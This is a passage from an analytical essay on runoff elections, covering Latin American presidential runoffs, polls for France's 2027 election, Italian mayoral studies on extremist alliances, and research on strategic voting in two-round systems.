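Chile's 2025 runoff also paired candidates from opposite ends of the political spectrum. Jeannette Jara belonged to the Communist Party, though she ran for a coalition that included the Christian Democrats. Kast, the founder of the Republican Party, stood well to the right of Chile's traditional conservatives. Two other right-wing candidates, Johannes Kaiser and Evelyn Matthei, won 13.9 and 12.5 per cent in the first round. Together with Kast, they won just over half the vote, so almost any right-wing finalist would have been the favourite against Jara.

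Matthei, the most moderate of the three, may have been squeezed in the same way as C. Left-wing voters would presumably have preferred her to Kast, and right-wing voters would have preferred her to Jara. But the other preferences of those who voted for Franco Parisi, a populist who took 19.7 per cent, are harder to guess. Matthei also finished fifth, so she would have needed far more than a few extra votes to reach the second round.

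### Majorities for candidates whom the press calls extreme

Jair Bolsonaro, a former army captain who praised Brazil's military dictatorship, won the presidency in 2018 with 55.1 per cent of the valid votes. He had won 46 per cent in the first round, about four points short of an outright victory. Support for the centre-right candidates had collapsed, and the Workers' Party had replaced Lula, whom the courts had barred, with Fernando Haddad less than a month before the vote. Polls suggested that Ciro Gomes, a centre-left candidate who came third with 12.5 per cent, would have had a better chance against Bolsonaro than Haddad did. If so, the first round eliminated a stronger opponent. But a candidate that close to a majority needs few extra votes, and Bolsonaro gained more than twice as many as he needed.

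The same person can lose one runoff and win a later one. Kast lost to the left-wing Gabriel Boric in 2021, by 55.9 to 44.1, and won four years later. Fujimori lost runoffs in 2011, 2016 and 2021, twice by less than half a point, before winning in June 2026. Euronews' *Conservative candidate Keiko Fujimori wins Peru's presidential election in runoff* (2026) calls her a conservative, while many of her opponents use harsher terms. According to the report, voters' main concern was crime, on which Fujimori promised an iron fist. Changes in the opponent and in what voters care about can make a candidate who lost before acceptable to a majority, or at least preferable to the alternative, and the runoff's rules do not exclude extremists as such.

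### Two verdicts on Latin American runoffs

Most Latin American countries now elect their presidents in two rounds. Cynthia McClintock's *Electoral Rules and Democracy in Latin America* (2018) compares them with the countries that kept plurality voting. Between 1990 and 2016, scores for the quality of democracy improved in the runoff countries and fell steeply in the others. McClintock argues that runoffs let new parties compete without splitting the vote and letting in an unpopular president. They also require the winner to appeal beyond a narrow base, which keeps presidents away from the ideological extremes. She argues that plurality voting protects old parties even when they are undemocratic, and that radicals benefit from the frustration of people who feel shut out. She accepts that runoff countries have more parties and that their presidents often lack a majority in Congress.

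Aníbal Pérez-Liñán warns in *Evaluating presidential runoff elections* (2006) that runoffs can make a country harder to govern where parties are weak, although supporters expect them to keep out unpopular candidates and give presidents a stronger mandate.

A runoff can give a landslide to a president whose party is small in Congress, as happened in Peru and Guatemala. In 1990 Alberto Fujimori came second in Peru's first round with 29 per cent, then beat Vargas Llosa with 62 per cent in the runoff. Jorge Serrano also trailed in the first round in Guatemala, then won the January 1991 runoff with 68 per cent. Fujimori shut down Congress in 1992 and stayed in power, but Serrano lost power when he tried the same in 1993.

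The two verdicts are partly about different things. McClintock asks how democratic countries became, while Pérez-Liñán asks whether presidents could govern, and a runoff could help with one and hurt the other. Neither comparison can rule out other causes, since countries chose their own rules. Few countries kept plurality voting, so Venezuela's collapse into dictatorship weighs heavily in the group's average. A runoff would not have stopped Hugo Chávez, who won 56 per cent of the vote in 1998. Bolsonaro, Castillo and Kast all won after the period McClintock studied, and their victories weaken her claim that runoffs keep presidents from the extremes. But they do not show that plurality voting would have done better, since on first-round votes alone Bolsonaro and Castillo would still have won and Jara would have beaten Kast.

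### The polls for France in 2027

France will hold the first round of its next presidential election on 18 April 2027 and the runoff on 2 May. Macron cannot stand again. In an Ifop poll of 27 to 30 November 2026, Marine Le Pen had between 34 and 39 per cent in all seven line-ups tested, including those detailed in PresiTracker2027's *Sondage Ifop pour LCI, Le Figaro, Sud Radio du 30 novembre 2026* (2026). With more than a third of the vote, she would be certain to reach the runoff however her opponents organised themselves. Ipsos and Harris polls from the following days put her slightly lower, between 29.5 and 34 per cent, still far ahead of everyone else.

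The contest is therefore mostly for second place, where the crowded field matters. In one of Ifop's line-ups, four candidates of the centre and right share 29.5 per cent: David Lisnard has 15, Édouard Philippe 8, Gabriel Attal 3.5 and Bruno Retailleau 3. Jean-Luc Mélenchon, of the radical left, finishes second with 17.5. Whether uniting behind one candidate would help depends on who it is. Alone, Lisnard has 22 per cent to Mélenchon's 20, but Philippe narrowly misses the runoff with 19 and Attal has just 13. In September, Reuters' *Far-right Le Pen and hard-left Melenchon seen reaching French presidential run-off* (2026) reported a survey in which Le Pen and Mélenchon qualified in all five scenarios. Lisnard has risen since then. A Harris poll published on 6 December put him level with Mélenchon in one first-round scenario, according to RTL's *Lisnard au coude-à-coude avec Mélenchon au premier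 tour* (2026).

Ifop's late-November figures show Le Pen ahead of every opponent tested in the runoff. *Les sondages de second tour, à l'envers*, a page by the poll aggregator Sondagio, compares these figures with two of its own calculations. One applies the site's estimates of vote transfers in the second round of the 2024 parliamentary elections, when the republican front was strong. The other removes 40 per cent of the anti-Le Pen vote, about the share needed to reproduce Macron's weaker result in 2022.

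| Opponent of Le Pen | Opponent's share in the Ifop poll (%) | With 2024 transfers (%) | With transfers weakened as in 2022 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Lisnard | 47 | 61.4 | 53.3 |
| Édouard Philippe | 43 | 56.2 | 48.0 |
| Raphaël Glucksmann | 41 | 43.5 | 36.1 |
| Gabriel Attal | 40 | 53.3 | 43.8 |
| Bruno Retailleau | 39 | 57.7 | 47.4 |
| Jean-Luc Mélenchon | 32 | 41.8 | 36.9 |

If the Ifop figures are right, Le Pen would beat each of these six rivals one against one. She is then no longer a Condorcet loser, and the first premise of the defence of runoffs is false. The outcome seems to depend heavily on how votes transfer between rounds. In the calculations, four of the six would beat her with the transfers of 2024, but only Lisnard would with those of 2022. Mélenchon loses in every column. The calculations are not forecasts, since they leave out people who skip the first round and assume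 that voters treat a presidential runoff like a contest for a local seat.

Other pollsters find a closer race. RTL reports that Lisnard and Le Pen are tied in the Harris runoff poll. An Odoxa poll, published on 24 November in Public Sénat's *Au deuxième tour, seuls David Lisnard et Edouard Philippe seraient préférés* (2026), found that voters preferred both Lisnard and Philippe to Le Pen, but no candidate was the choice of a majority in any pairing. Many voters may therefore want neither finalist. Published voting intentions normally exclude these people, so a candidate can lead even if most of the electorate rejects them.

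That group would be largest if Le Pen met Mélenchon. According to RTL's *Un second tour Mélenchon-Le Pen ferait-il fuir les électeurs* (2026), an Ifop poll of 18 November suggests that abstention could then exceed 31.1 per cent of registered voters. It reached that level in 1969, when the Communists, who had narrowly come third, refused to choose between the conservative Georges Pompidou and the centrist Alain Poher.

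## Do runoffs weaken extremists before anyone votes?

An extreme party can influence an election that it has no chance of winning. In a single-round contest, it can take enough votes from a moderate on the same side of politics to make the moderate lose, so the moderate may offer it policies or posts in return for an alliance. A runoff can remove this threat, because the moderate can pick up the extreme party's voters in the second round without a deal.

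The economists Massimo Bordignon, Tommaso Nannicini and Guido Tabellini modeled this idea mathematically in *Single Round vs Runoff Elections under Plurality Rule* (2016) and tested it on Italian mayoral elections in *Moderating Political Extremism* (2016).

### An alliance that neither moderate wants

The model has four parties, two moderate and two extreme. Suppose that 100 people vote and that their opinions run from 0 to 10.

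| Party | Position | Voters |
|---|---|---|
| Far left | 0 | 15 |
| Centre-left | 2 | 30 to 40 |
| Centre-right | 8 | 30 to 40 |
| Far right | 10 | 15 |

The two moderate parties have 70 voters between them. Each expects 35, but up to five may switch from one party to the other before polling day, and nobody knows which way they will go.

Parties care about policy and the rewards of office, such as posts. Before the election, two neighbouring parties can unite behind one candidate if they agree on how to divide the posts and on a joint programme between their two positions. A party that stands alone can promise only its own position. Everyone votes for the programme closest to their own views.

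Under plurality voting, if all four parties stand alone, each moderate party wins half the time and the extremist parties never win. But if the two right-wing parties ally, they have at least 45 votes and the centre-left has at most 40, so the centre-left is certain to lose unless it allies with the far left. If the right has not allied, an alliance with the far left raises the centre-left's chance of winning from 50% to 100%. Each moderate party therefore gains from an alliance whatever the other side does.

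| Alliances | Centre-left's chance of winning, single round (%) | Centre-left's chance of winning, runoff (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 |
| Right only | 0 | 50 |
| Left only | 100 | 50 |
| Both sides | 50 | 50 |

When the moderates on both sides ally with extremists, each has the same chance of winning as if neither had, but has to share posts and compromise on policy. Bordignon and colleagues call this a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side's best move leaves both worse off.

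A runoff removes the moderates' reason to ally with extremists. If only the right has allied, the centre-left still comes second in the first round, ahead of the far left. The far left's 15 voters prefer a programme at 2 to anything on the right, so they back the centre-left in the second round, and each side again has an even chance of winning. Moderates would give up posts and policy in an alliance and gain nothing, so all four parties stand alone and the winner governs with a programme at 2 or 8.

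How far an alliance moves policy depends on the bargaining between its parties. The far left is further from the right than the centre-left is, so it has more to lose if the talks fail and the right wins. This leaves the joint programme closer to the moderate's position than to the extremist's. If the two alliances settle on 1.5 and 8.5, policy moves by seven points whenever power changes hands, compared with six points under a runoff. The variance of policy, a measure of how much it fluctuates, is 27 per cent lower with the runoff. For any positions that fit the model, the reduction is less than 56 per cent.

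### When the threat comes back

The argument depends on extremist voters returning for the second round. Suppose the centre-right and far right have allied, the centre-left runs alone, and five of the far left's 15 voters stay home. The centre-left then wins only if at least three voters have switched to it from the centre-right, which has roughly a one-in-four chance of happening. If ten far-left voters stay home, the centre-left cannot win, and the far left has as much bargaining power as it would in a single round.

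In Italian runoffs, many of these voters do stay at home. An earlier version of the study, Bordignon, Nannicini and Tabellini (2013), found that turnout in the median contest fell between rounds by about half the number of votes that eliminated candidates had won. If everyone else voted in both rounds, about half of the eliminated candidates' supporters stayed at home. That would weaken the effect of the runoff but not remove it. But the figure covers the supporters of all eliminated candidates, and those of extreme parties may behave differently.

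Most runoff systems also let a candidate win outright with more than half of the first-round vote, which helps an alliance. In one version of the model, this rule cuts a lone moderate's chance of beating an allied opponent from one-half to three-eighths, but the moderate would have no chance in a single-round election.

Endorsements between the rounds work in the moderates' favour. An eliminated extreme party prefers the finalist closer to its own views and may get some posts for helping, so it will settle for little. The moderate can therefore wait and seek the endorsement only if the first round went badly. This works less well if the parties can renegotiate everything between rounds, because a moderate who is behind might have to make large concessions. Italian law limits such bargaining. A party that endorses a finalist gets a share of the winner's extra council seats but has to sign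 the programme that the finalist published before the first round.

The electorate also has to be polarised, with the two moderate parties more than five points apart on this scale. If they stood at 3 and 7, they could merge into a centre party at 5, which would win under either rule. With moderates at 2 and 8, the merger would not work because the centre-left's voters are closer to the far left than to a party at 5. Adding a separate centre party changes little if it is no larger than the extremes. In a runoff it allies with one of the moderate parties, and the alliance still excludes the extremes.

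The result also requires the moderate parties to be larger than the extreme ones. If the far left and far right had 35 voters each and the two moderate parties 15 each, the extremes would reach the runoff without allies and could count on the moderate voters nearest them in the final. They would have no need to compromise, so the runoff would make policy more extreme. The moderates could prevent this only by merging, if their positions were close enough. This condition limits how well the model applies to France today, where Marine Le Pen has about a third of the first-round vote in the polls and the conservatives beside her have much less.

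The model allows alliances only between two neighbouring parties. It rules out a pact between the far left and far right on the grounds that voters would not support one, and Bordignon and colleagues note that such pacts tend not to last in practice. An alliance of the far left, centre-left and centre-right would need a programme close to 8, or the centre-right's voters would switch to the far right. The two left-wing parties would refuse unless they cared much more about posts than about policy.

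Finally, everyone in the model votes sincerely, for the programme they like best. If some far-left voters instead backed the centre-left in a single round to keep the right out, the far left's threat would be weaker and the two systems would produce more similar results. With strategic voters, the model has several possible outcomes, and in some of them a runoff strengthens the extremes.

### Who decides to stand

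The four parties in this model already exist and choose only whether to ally. In an older model, Osborne and Slivinski's *A Model of Political Competition with Citizen-Candidates* (1996), citizens decide whether to run at all, and the winner carries out the policy he or she likes best. More people run when the cost of running is low or the benefit of winning is high. Two-candidate contests are more likely under plurality voting than under a runoff, and candidates' positions are closer together under a runoff.

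The second result arises because a runoff gives a newcomer in the middle a better chance. If voters are spread evenly from 0 to 10 and two candidates stand at 2 and 8, a newcomer at 3.5 would get 30 per cent of the vote, against 27.5 for the candidate at 2 and 42.5 for the candidate at 8. The newcomer would lose under plurality voting, but in a two-round election would reach the runoff and win it by 57.5 to 42.5. To be safe from such newcomers, two rivals must stand no more than five points apart in a two-round election, compared with 6.7 points under plurality voting.

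In the Italian model, a runoff frees moderates from relying on neighbouring extremists, whereas here candidates move towards the centre because they fear a new centrist will enter the race. The first effect needs voters who are too polarised to support a centre party, and the second needs enough voters in the middle to make a centrist a threat.

In 2023 Osborne and Slivinski corrected their claim that if three candidates stand in a runoff system at different positions, each must get a third of the first-round vote. The economist Benjamin Solow had shown that other divisions are possible. The correction does not concern the comparison of two-candidate contests. Solow's own model, in which nobody knows exactly how voters will divide, is less reassuring. According to Bordignon and colleagues, it shows that the Condorcet loser on first-round preferences, the candidate who would lose to each rival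 one-on-one, may reach the final and win.

Contrary to common expectation, Steven Callander argued in a 2005 article that runoffs don't necessarily produce more than two serious candidates. Two established parties can choose positions that leave no room for a third, so the number of parties depends partly on how many there were when the system began. In an earlier paper, *Electoral Competition with Entry*, he found that the runoff model matched real elections better than the plurality model when there was one seat to fill, but worse when parties competed in many districts at once.

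The vote share needed to win outright also matters. *Electoral competition with entry under non-majoritarian run-off rules* (2017) analyses systems in which a candidate can win outright with less than half the vote, as in Argentine presidential elections. Two established parties may be able to keep a newcomer out under such a rule, even in some settings where they could not under plurality voting. They may do so even with positions far apart, so this type of runoff need not bring the candidates closer together.

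### The test in Italian towns

Since a reform in 1993, Italian towns with fewer than 15,000 inhabitants have elected their mayors in a single round. Larger towns hold a runoff two weeks later if nobody wins more than half of the vote. Bordignon and colleagues compared towns just above and just below the 15,000 cutoff, a method called regression discontinuity design. These towns should be alike in other ways, so a sudden jump in an outcome at the cutoff is probably an effect of the voting rule.

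The data cover 2,027 mayoral terms in 661 towns of 10,000 to 20,000 inhabitants, from elections between 1993 and 2007. Within this range, the only rules that change with population are the runoff and the council election rules that go with it. The nearest other thresholds, where mayors' pay and the size of the council change, are at 10,000 and 30,000.

Italian politics at the time fitted the model's conditions well. In the 2001 national election, the centre-right averaged 41.7 per cent of the vote in these towns and the centre-left 32.4 per cent, according to the online appendix by Bordignon, Nannicini and Tabellini (2015). The more radical left averaged 8.8 per cent, the centrist parties 6.1 per cent, and the Northern League, which they class as the extreme right, 4.1 per cent. None of these shares jumped at 15,000 inhabitants.

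The study measured extremists' influence through the business property tax, which towns could set largely as they liked and which left-wing mayors tended to set higher. If extreme parties push the left and right alliances further apart in single-round towns, the tax rate there should change more from one mayor to the next, and differ more between similar towns, than in runoff towns. The study measured both. It also recorded how often Rifondazione Comunista, the Communist party of the time, stood apart from the main centre-left alliance. The party usually won between 4 and 8 per cent of the national vote.

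The table shows the jump at 15,000 inhabitants, where towns switch from single-round to runoff elections. The range covers the results from six ways of fitting the trend on either side of that threshold.

| Outcome | Main estimate | Relative change | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of candidates for mayor | +1.10 | +29% | +1.10 to +1.73 |
| Variance of the tax rate over time | −0.455 | −61% | −0.24 to −0.70 |
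| Variance of the tax rate between towns | −0.659 | −71% | −0.31 to −0.94 |
| Chance that the Communists stood apart from the centre-left | +17 points | More than doubled | +7 to +26 points |

The result on candidates is the best supported. All six estimates are statistically significant, meaning chance alone would rarely produce a jump this large. Before the 1993 reform, when councils chose the mayor, the number of party lists did not jump at the 15,000 threshold. After the 2001 census, the number of candidates rose by 27 per cent in the 33 towns that moved above the threshold and fell by 34 per cent in the nine that moved below it. Bordignon and colleagues take this as evidence against Callander's argument, since the effect did not depend on which system a town had started with. That evidence is thin because one group has only nine towns, and Callander's argument was about party systems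 that had had longer to settle.

They also found no sign that voters in single-round towns were abandoning the third-placed candidate, so they attribute the difference to the parties' choices. Studies of Brazilian mayoral elections, where the rules change at 200,000 registered voters, have reached different results. Chamon, de Mello and Firpo found more serious candidates under the runoff rule, while Fujiwara found no clear effect on the number of candidates and some evidence of strategic voting.

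The result on the Communists is the most direct evidence about alliances with extremists, but also the weakest. In many towns, parties stood under local names, so Bordignon and colleagues could use only 1,045 elections, about half of the total. When the Communist party was not on the ballot, they could not tell whether it had joined the centre-left or had no local branch. They could not repeat the test on the right, where the extreme parties were either tiny or confined to certain regions.

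The researchers' university publicised the study under the title *Why Extremist Parties Do Not Win Runoff Elections*. That title goes beyond the evidence, because the study examines alliances, candidates and taxes, not which parties win.

### How much can the tax rates prove?

The fall in tax volatility is large, but there are reasons to doubt that extremists explain it. One reason is that the statistical evidence is uncertain. The margin of error on the main estimate for variance over time runs from a fall of about 13 per cent to a fall of 100 per cent. Two of the six estimates for variance between towns are not statistically significant.

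The fall in variance also seems too big for the theory. In the 2016 model, a runoff can cut the variance of policy by at most 56 per cent. Both main estimates are larger, though the margin of error includes smaller falls. In the towns where Bordignon and colleagues could identify the mayor's politics, left-wing mayors set the tax rate only 0.209 points higher on average than right-wing mayors. If a town alternated between two rates that far apart, the variance would be about 0.01, but the actual variance just below the threshold was about 0.75.

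Nearly all of the variation in tax rates therefore came from something other than the average gap between left and right. Extreme parties could still be responsible if tax rates depended heavily on how strong those parties were within a mayor's alliance, but the data don't include the members of most alliances. Bordignon and colleagues ruled out one other explanation, that mayors in runoff towns stayed in office longer. Neither the length of mayors' terms nor the share of mayors in a second term jumped at the threshold.

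Huynh, Rohde and colleagues (2020), in *Political Extremism and Election System*, reproduced the results and then calculated how strong a hidden difference between the two groups of towns would have to be to explain them away. In one of their main comparisons, it would have to account for about 15 per cent of the remaining variation in both the electoral rule and the number of candidates to explain away the result for the number of candidates. A hidden difference that accounted for 6 per cent of each would be enough to make that result statistically insignificant.

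They suggested that party funding, organised crime and local business rules might also change at 15,000 inhabitants, but said they did not know enough about Italy to judge. They found an unusual cluster of towns on one side of the threshold in the 1991 census. Since the reform came two years later, towns could hardly have adjusted their populations to choose their electoral system. They also pointed out that only the number of lists could be checked for the years before 1993. The business property tax was new in 1993, so nobody can test whether its volatility already differed between towns above and below the threshold.

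Huynh and colleagues concluded that the study applies well to Italian towns near the threshold in that period but poorly to other places and times. The Five Star Movement and the League under Matteo Salvini have since grown, and the centre-left and centre-right no longer dominate as they did. The condition that moderate parties be larger than extreme ones may therefore not hold even in the same towns.

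In *Policy outcomes of single and double-ballot elections*, Ferraresi, Rizzo and Zanardi used data on all Italian municipalities from 2001 to 2007 and found that taxes, charges and day-to-day spending per head were lower in towns above 15,000 inhabitants than in smaller ones, but only if the mayor did not need a broad coalition. This fits the idea that mayors have to spend money to keep allies, but it does not show that extreme allies cost more than moderate ones. A second rule also changes at the threshold. Above 15,000 inhabitants several lists can back the same candidate for mayor, while below it each candidate can have only one. Bordignon and colleagues found no jump at the threshold in the number of lists behind the winning candidate, which suggests that this second rule had little effect on their results.

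### More visible but less influential

In the model, more extremists run in a runoff system than in a single-round one, but they have less influence over policy. An extreme party's first-round vote is therefore a misleading measure of its power. In a single-round system, the same party might not run because it has already obtained part of its programme through an alliance.

The effect could change over time. Bordignon and colleagues studied a fourteen-year period and warn that they did not examine how runoffs affect the number of parties or their positions in the long run. The first round of a runoff system lets extreme parties survive and stay visible, which could help them gain support in a crisis. In a single-round system, they might join a larger party and eventually disappear into it. But single-round elections may also keep out new parties that voters want.

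They also advise against applying their results to other settings, such as primary elections. The results may not apply to French parliamentary elections either, because a third candidate can sometimes stay in the second round. An extreme party that qualifies can then threaten to split the vote in that round too. Vincent Pons and Clémence Tricaud have measured the effects of a third candidate staying in.

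## How does strategic voting change the result?

The model of the Italian towns assumes that everybody votes sincerely, as do the examples of Abel, Baker and Cole and of L, C and E. Real voters can look ahead to the runoff and vote strategically, which means choosing someone other than their favourite in the first round because they expect a better final result.

### Three ways to use a first-round vote

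Some voters abandon a favourite who cannot win to help an acceptable candidate reach the runoff. In one line-up of the Ifop poll of late November 2026, for example, David Lisnard would replace Jean-Luc Mélenchon in the runoff against Marine Le Pen if a fifth of those supporting the three other centre and right candidates switched to him. In the same poll, he also did much better against her than Mélenchon did.

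Voters can also have a motive to abandon a favourite who is strong in the first round but weak in the second. In the centre-squeeze example, L has 38 first choices, E has 37 and C has 25, and L loses the runoff to E. If seven of L's supporters vote for C instead, C reaches the runoff and beats E by 63 to 37, so L's supporters get their second choice instead of their last. *Voter Beliefs and Strategic Voting in Two-Round Elections* notes that plurality voting creates no such motive.

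Other voters try to choose a weak opponent for their favourite, a tactic known as pushover. Suppose E has 45 votes, C has 28 and L has 27. All of L's supporters prefer C to E, so C would beat E in the runoff by 55 to 45. But half of C's supporters prefer E to L, so E would beat L by 59 to 41. If two of E's supporters vote for L in the first round, L overtakes C and E wins the runoff. The tactic is risky, because L may have more support than in the polls, and because E might have needed those two votes to win outright.

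In two-round elections, many voters back their favourite in the first round because they can vote again in the second. The French political scientist Maurice Duverger argued in the 1950s that a single round drives voters towards the two strongest candidates, while a second round lets them vote for their favourite in the first. Niou (2001) supports part of this in theory, finding that voters need to vote strategically more often under plurality voting than under a runoff. But voters who back their favourite may find that no candidate they like reaches the second round, as many left-wing voters did in France in 2002.

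### A first round with only two serious candidates

In *A Theory of Strategic Voting in Runoff Elections* (2013), the economist Laurent Bouton challenged Duverger's view. He considers a divided majority, in which most voters prefer both A and B to C but disagree about which of the two is better. C is therefore the Condorcet loser, but has the support of a united minority.

Voters in the model care only about who wins, so a vote matters only if it breaks a tie or carries a candidate past the share needed to win outright. Each voter chooses based on which of these events is most likely. Some people vote in only one round, so C always has a small chance of an unexpected win in a runoff.

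Suppose that, of every 100 voters, 30 prefer A, 26 prefer B and 44 prefer C, and that a candidate needs more than half of the vote to win outright. Suppose also that everyone expects the whole majority to vote for A. A supporter of B then reasons as follows:

1. A vote for B helps only if B is about to tie for a place in the runoff, which is almost impossible because nobody else is voting for B.
2. A vote for A helps if A is one vote short of an outright win, because it avoids a runoff that C might win.
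3. The second event is unlikely, but far likelier than the first, so it is better to vote for A.

Every supporter of B reaches the same conclusion, and nobody gains by changing their own vote alone, which makes this an equilibrium. If everyone instead expects the majority to vote for B, the same reasoning leads even A's 30 supporters to vote for B. A can then get no votes despite being the Condorcet winner. Bouton suggests this could happen when B is already in office and voters expect each other to rally to the incumbent.

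The argument depends on some risk that C will win the runoff. If exactly the same people voted in both rounds, a candidate one vote short of a majority in the first would be certain to win the second, and B's supporters would lose nothing by voting for B. C must also have enough support to be a threat, which in the model means at least 6.7 per cent when the winner needs half of the vote. Electorates do change between rounds, as Romania's did in 2025. A dislike of voting twice would also give B's supporters a reason not to vote for B.

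Sincere voting can also be an equilibrium. Suppose A has 30 supporters, B has 26 and C has 44. Because A and B are close, a single vote is most likely to matter by deciding which of them meets C in the runoff, so the majority who support A or B each vote for their favourite. If A instead has 38 supporters and B has 18, B is too far behind A, and B's supporters do better by voting for A to try to give A an outright win in the first round.

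This last calculation requires voters to compare tiny probabilities, which real voters don't do. In the model, with an electorate of 1,000, the chance that one vote has either effect is well below one in a trillion, and the two chances are close to each other. The result is easier to believe as an account of expectations, because people who think only two candidates matter will vote in a way that keeps the others out of contention.

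This strategic voting does not help C when the winner needs half of the vote, because the majority unites against C in the first or second round. C wins only in a rare upset. Strategic voting may, however, defeat the more popular of the two candidates the majority likes.

### How a 40 per cent rule can elect the Condorcet loser

Some countries let a candidate win outright with less than half of the vote. Costa Rica requires 40 per cent. Bouton shows that such rules can do worse than plurality voting, although their defenders see them as a compromise that avoids needless runoffs but still stops a candidate with narrow support.

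Suppose a candidate needs 40 per cent of the vote to win in the first round, and A has 30 supporters, B has 29 and C has 41. If everybody votes sincerely, C wins in the first round. B's supporters can anticipate this, and they have two ways to try to prevent it.

B's supporters can either vote for B or move to A and try to beat C directly, but A is 11 points behind C. A vote for either A or B lowers C's share of the total, so it may push C below 40 per cent and force a runoff, which C would almost certainly lose. Since A and B are nearly level, a vote for B may also decide which of them reaches the runoff. Each of B's supporters therefore does better to vote for B, and A's supporters reason the same way about A. The majority stays divided and C wins, both at this election and at any later one with the same support.

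To elect A in the first round, 12 of B's 29 supporters would have to switch together, so one who switches alone achieves nothing. Under plurality voting there is no runoff, so the only way to stop C is to vote for the stronger of the other two. Once a poll shows A ahead of B, B's supporters have a reason to switch to A, and the split in the vote against C tends to disappear.

Bouton calls this the Ortega effect, after Nicaragua's 2006 presidential election. Daniel Ortega, the leader of the left-wing Sandinistas, won with 38 per cent of the vote against two right-wing candidates, Eduardo Montealegre with 28.3 and José Rizo with 27.1. Under Nicaraguan law, a candidate could win without a runoff with 40 per cent, or with 35 per cent and a lead of five points. Ortega had lost the three previous presidential elections with about the same share or more. Right-wing voters stayed divided even though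 polls had indicated that this would give him an outright win.

The case fits the theory but does not prove it, because the ballots do not show how many of Rizo's supporters preferred Montealegre to Ortega, and party loyalty alone would have produced the same split. The effect also occurs only when A and B are almost level and C is just above the threshold. It cannot occur in French presidential elections or in the larger Italian towns, where a candidate needs more than half of the vote to win in the first round.

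### Which patterns survive small mistakes

In Bouton's example, C's supporters do not care whether A or B wins if C loses. Bouton and Gratton (2015), in *Majority runoff elections*, drop this simplification and allow voters to have any order and strength of preference among three candidates. They study elections in which a candidate needs a majority to win outright, and keep only the equilibria that survive any slight disturbance, such as a few voters making mistakes.

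For each possible pair of candidates, an equilibrium in which those two share all the votes always survives. At most one other kind of equilibrium survives, in which all three candidates get votes. Some people vote strategically in that kind too, so an equilibrium in which everyone votes sincerely never survives.

When every kind of voter is present, some voters could always do better by voting differently. If the closest contest is for second place, the leader's supporters could vote for the candidate they want the leader to face in the runoff. If the leader is close to winning outright, some supporters of the third candidate would do better to vote for the leader than to risk a runoff won by someone they like less.

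Pushover is also ruled out, because it requires voters to know the likely result more precisely than they can learn from polls. The little evidence there is is consistent with this. Bouton and Gratton cite research by political scientist André Blais that found strategic voting but no sign of pushover in the 2002 French election.

The Condorcet loser does not win in any of the surviving equilibria, except through an upset in the runoff. The Condorcet winner may still miss the runoff, because strategic voting can prevent a centre squeeze only if enough voters agree on which candidates to abandon. Bouton and Gratton give Peru's 2006 election as an example. Polls suggested that the conservative Lourdes Flores would have beaten either main rival head to head, but she narrowly came third, behind the nationalist Ollanta Humala and Alan García, who won the runoff.

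### Brazilian towns on either side of the runoff threshold

Like the Italian study, Fujiwara's *A regression discontinuity test of strategic voting and Duverger's law* (2011) compared towns on either side of a threshold, using Brazilian mayoral elections from 1996 to 2008. Only towns with more than 200,000 registered voters could hold a runoff. Voting is compulsory in Brazil, and the courts, not the mayors, keep the electoral rolls, so a town could hardly choose which side of the threshold it was on.

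According to Leal (2017), in *Eleições em dois turnos, competição política e gasto público*, Fujiwara found that candidates in third place or lower won about 15 per cent of the vote in single-round towns and 23 per cent in runoff towns. Candidates in fourth place or lower won 4 and 8 per cent, respectively. Leal added the 2012 elections and found a smaller gap of 5 points for candidates in third place or lower.

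Fujiwara concluded that a single round causes voters to abandon the third-placed candidate for one of the top two. The effect was stronger in close elections, where a strategic vote is more useful, and differences in the number, parties or backgrounds of the candidates did not explain it. On this evidence, Duverger was partly right, and the rule may lead up to about one voter in twelve to back a different candidate. Bordignon and colleagues found no such shift in the Italian towns.

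The Brazilian comparison shows that fewer voters desert the weaker candidates in runoff towns, but it does not show that people there vote sincerely. It also counts votes by candidates' rank, not their ideology, so the extra 8 points could have gone to moderates or extremists.

### Paying people to vote

In a laboratory, researchers can set each voter's preferences and change only the voting rule. In *Runoff Elections in the Laboratory* (Bouton, Gallego and colleagues, 2019), participants voted in divided-majority elections like the ones above, some under plurality voting and some with a majority runoff. They knew the probability of each type of voter but not the actual number of each.

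The majority united behind one candidate about as often with a runoff as without one, even in settings where sincere voting was an equilibrium only with a runoff. Bouton and colleagues think this was partly a mistake, since participants paid too much attention to the first round and too little to the second chance. They found no significant difference between the rules in who won or in how well voters did, but the runoff was more costly because second rounds were frequent. They note that the first-round leader also wins about 70 per cent of runoffs in American primaries, though supporters of runoffs care about the other 30 per cent.

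An earlier experiment by Rebecca Morton and Thomas Rietz had a different result. According to *Strategic, Sincere and Heuristic Voting under Four Election Rules* (Blais, Laslier and colleagues, 2009), the minority's candidate was much less likely to win with a runoff than under plurality voting, even when plurality voters could use polls to coordinate. The two findings are compatible because a runoff protects a majority that fails to unite in the first round, but makes little difference if the majority has already united.

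### Five candidates on a line

Blais and colleagues ran their own experiments with 734 participants in Paris, Lille and Montreal, in groups of 21 or 63. Five candidates stood on a scale from 0 to 20: extremists at 1 and 19, moderates at 6 and 14, and a centrist at 10. The voters were spread evenly along the scale, so the centrist was the Condorcet winner. Each participant was paid for one randomly drawn election, receiving 20 euros or Canadian dollars minus the distance between their position and the winner's. Each group voted four times in a row under the same rule and saw the results each time.

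The table combines their figures with the final count for one and two rounds from *Sorting Out Mechanical and Psychological Effects in Candidate Elections* (Van der Straeten, Sauger and colleagues, 2012).

| Rule | Elections | Won by the centrist (%) | Won by an extremist (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 92 | 49 | 0 |
| Two rounds | 92 | 58 | 0 |
| Approval voting | 24 | 79 | 0 |
| Instant-runoff voting | 16 | 0 | 0 |

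Every rule seems to do well in the last column, but the test was easy. Each extremist was the closest candidate to only four of the 21 voters, and would have lost to any of the three candidates nearer the centre. The experiment does not show what happens when an extremist starts with 40 per cent of the vote.

Under instant-runoff voting, participants in the experiment mostly ranked the candidates sincerely, perhaps because working out a better ranking was too hard. When the extremists were eliminated, their votes passed to the moderates next to them. Each moderate then had about eight of the 21 votes and the centrist had at most five, so the centrist was eliminated next. This pattern, called the centre squeeze, occurred in all 16 elections. Under approval voting, participants behaved much as strategic theory predicts, and the centrist won 19 of the 24 elections.

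The centrist won two-round elections nine percentage points more often than single-round ones, but the difference is not statistically significant. Strategic voting helps to explain why it is so small. When Van der Straeten and colleagues applied the two-round rule to the ballots from the single-round elections, they found that the centrist would have won 71 per cent of the time, 22 points more often than under the single-round rule. But people voted differently when they knew there would be a runoff, which reduced the centrist's gain by 13 points.

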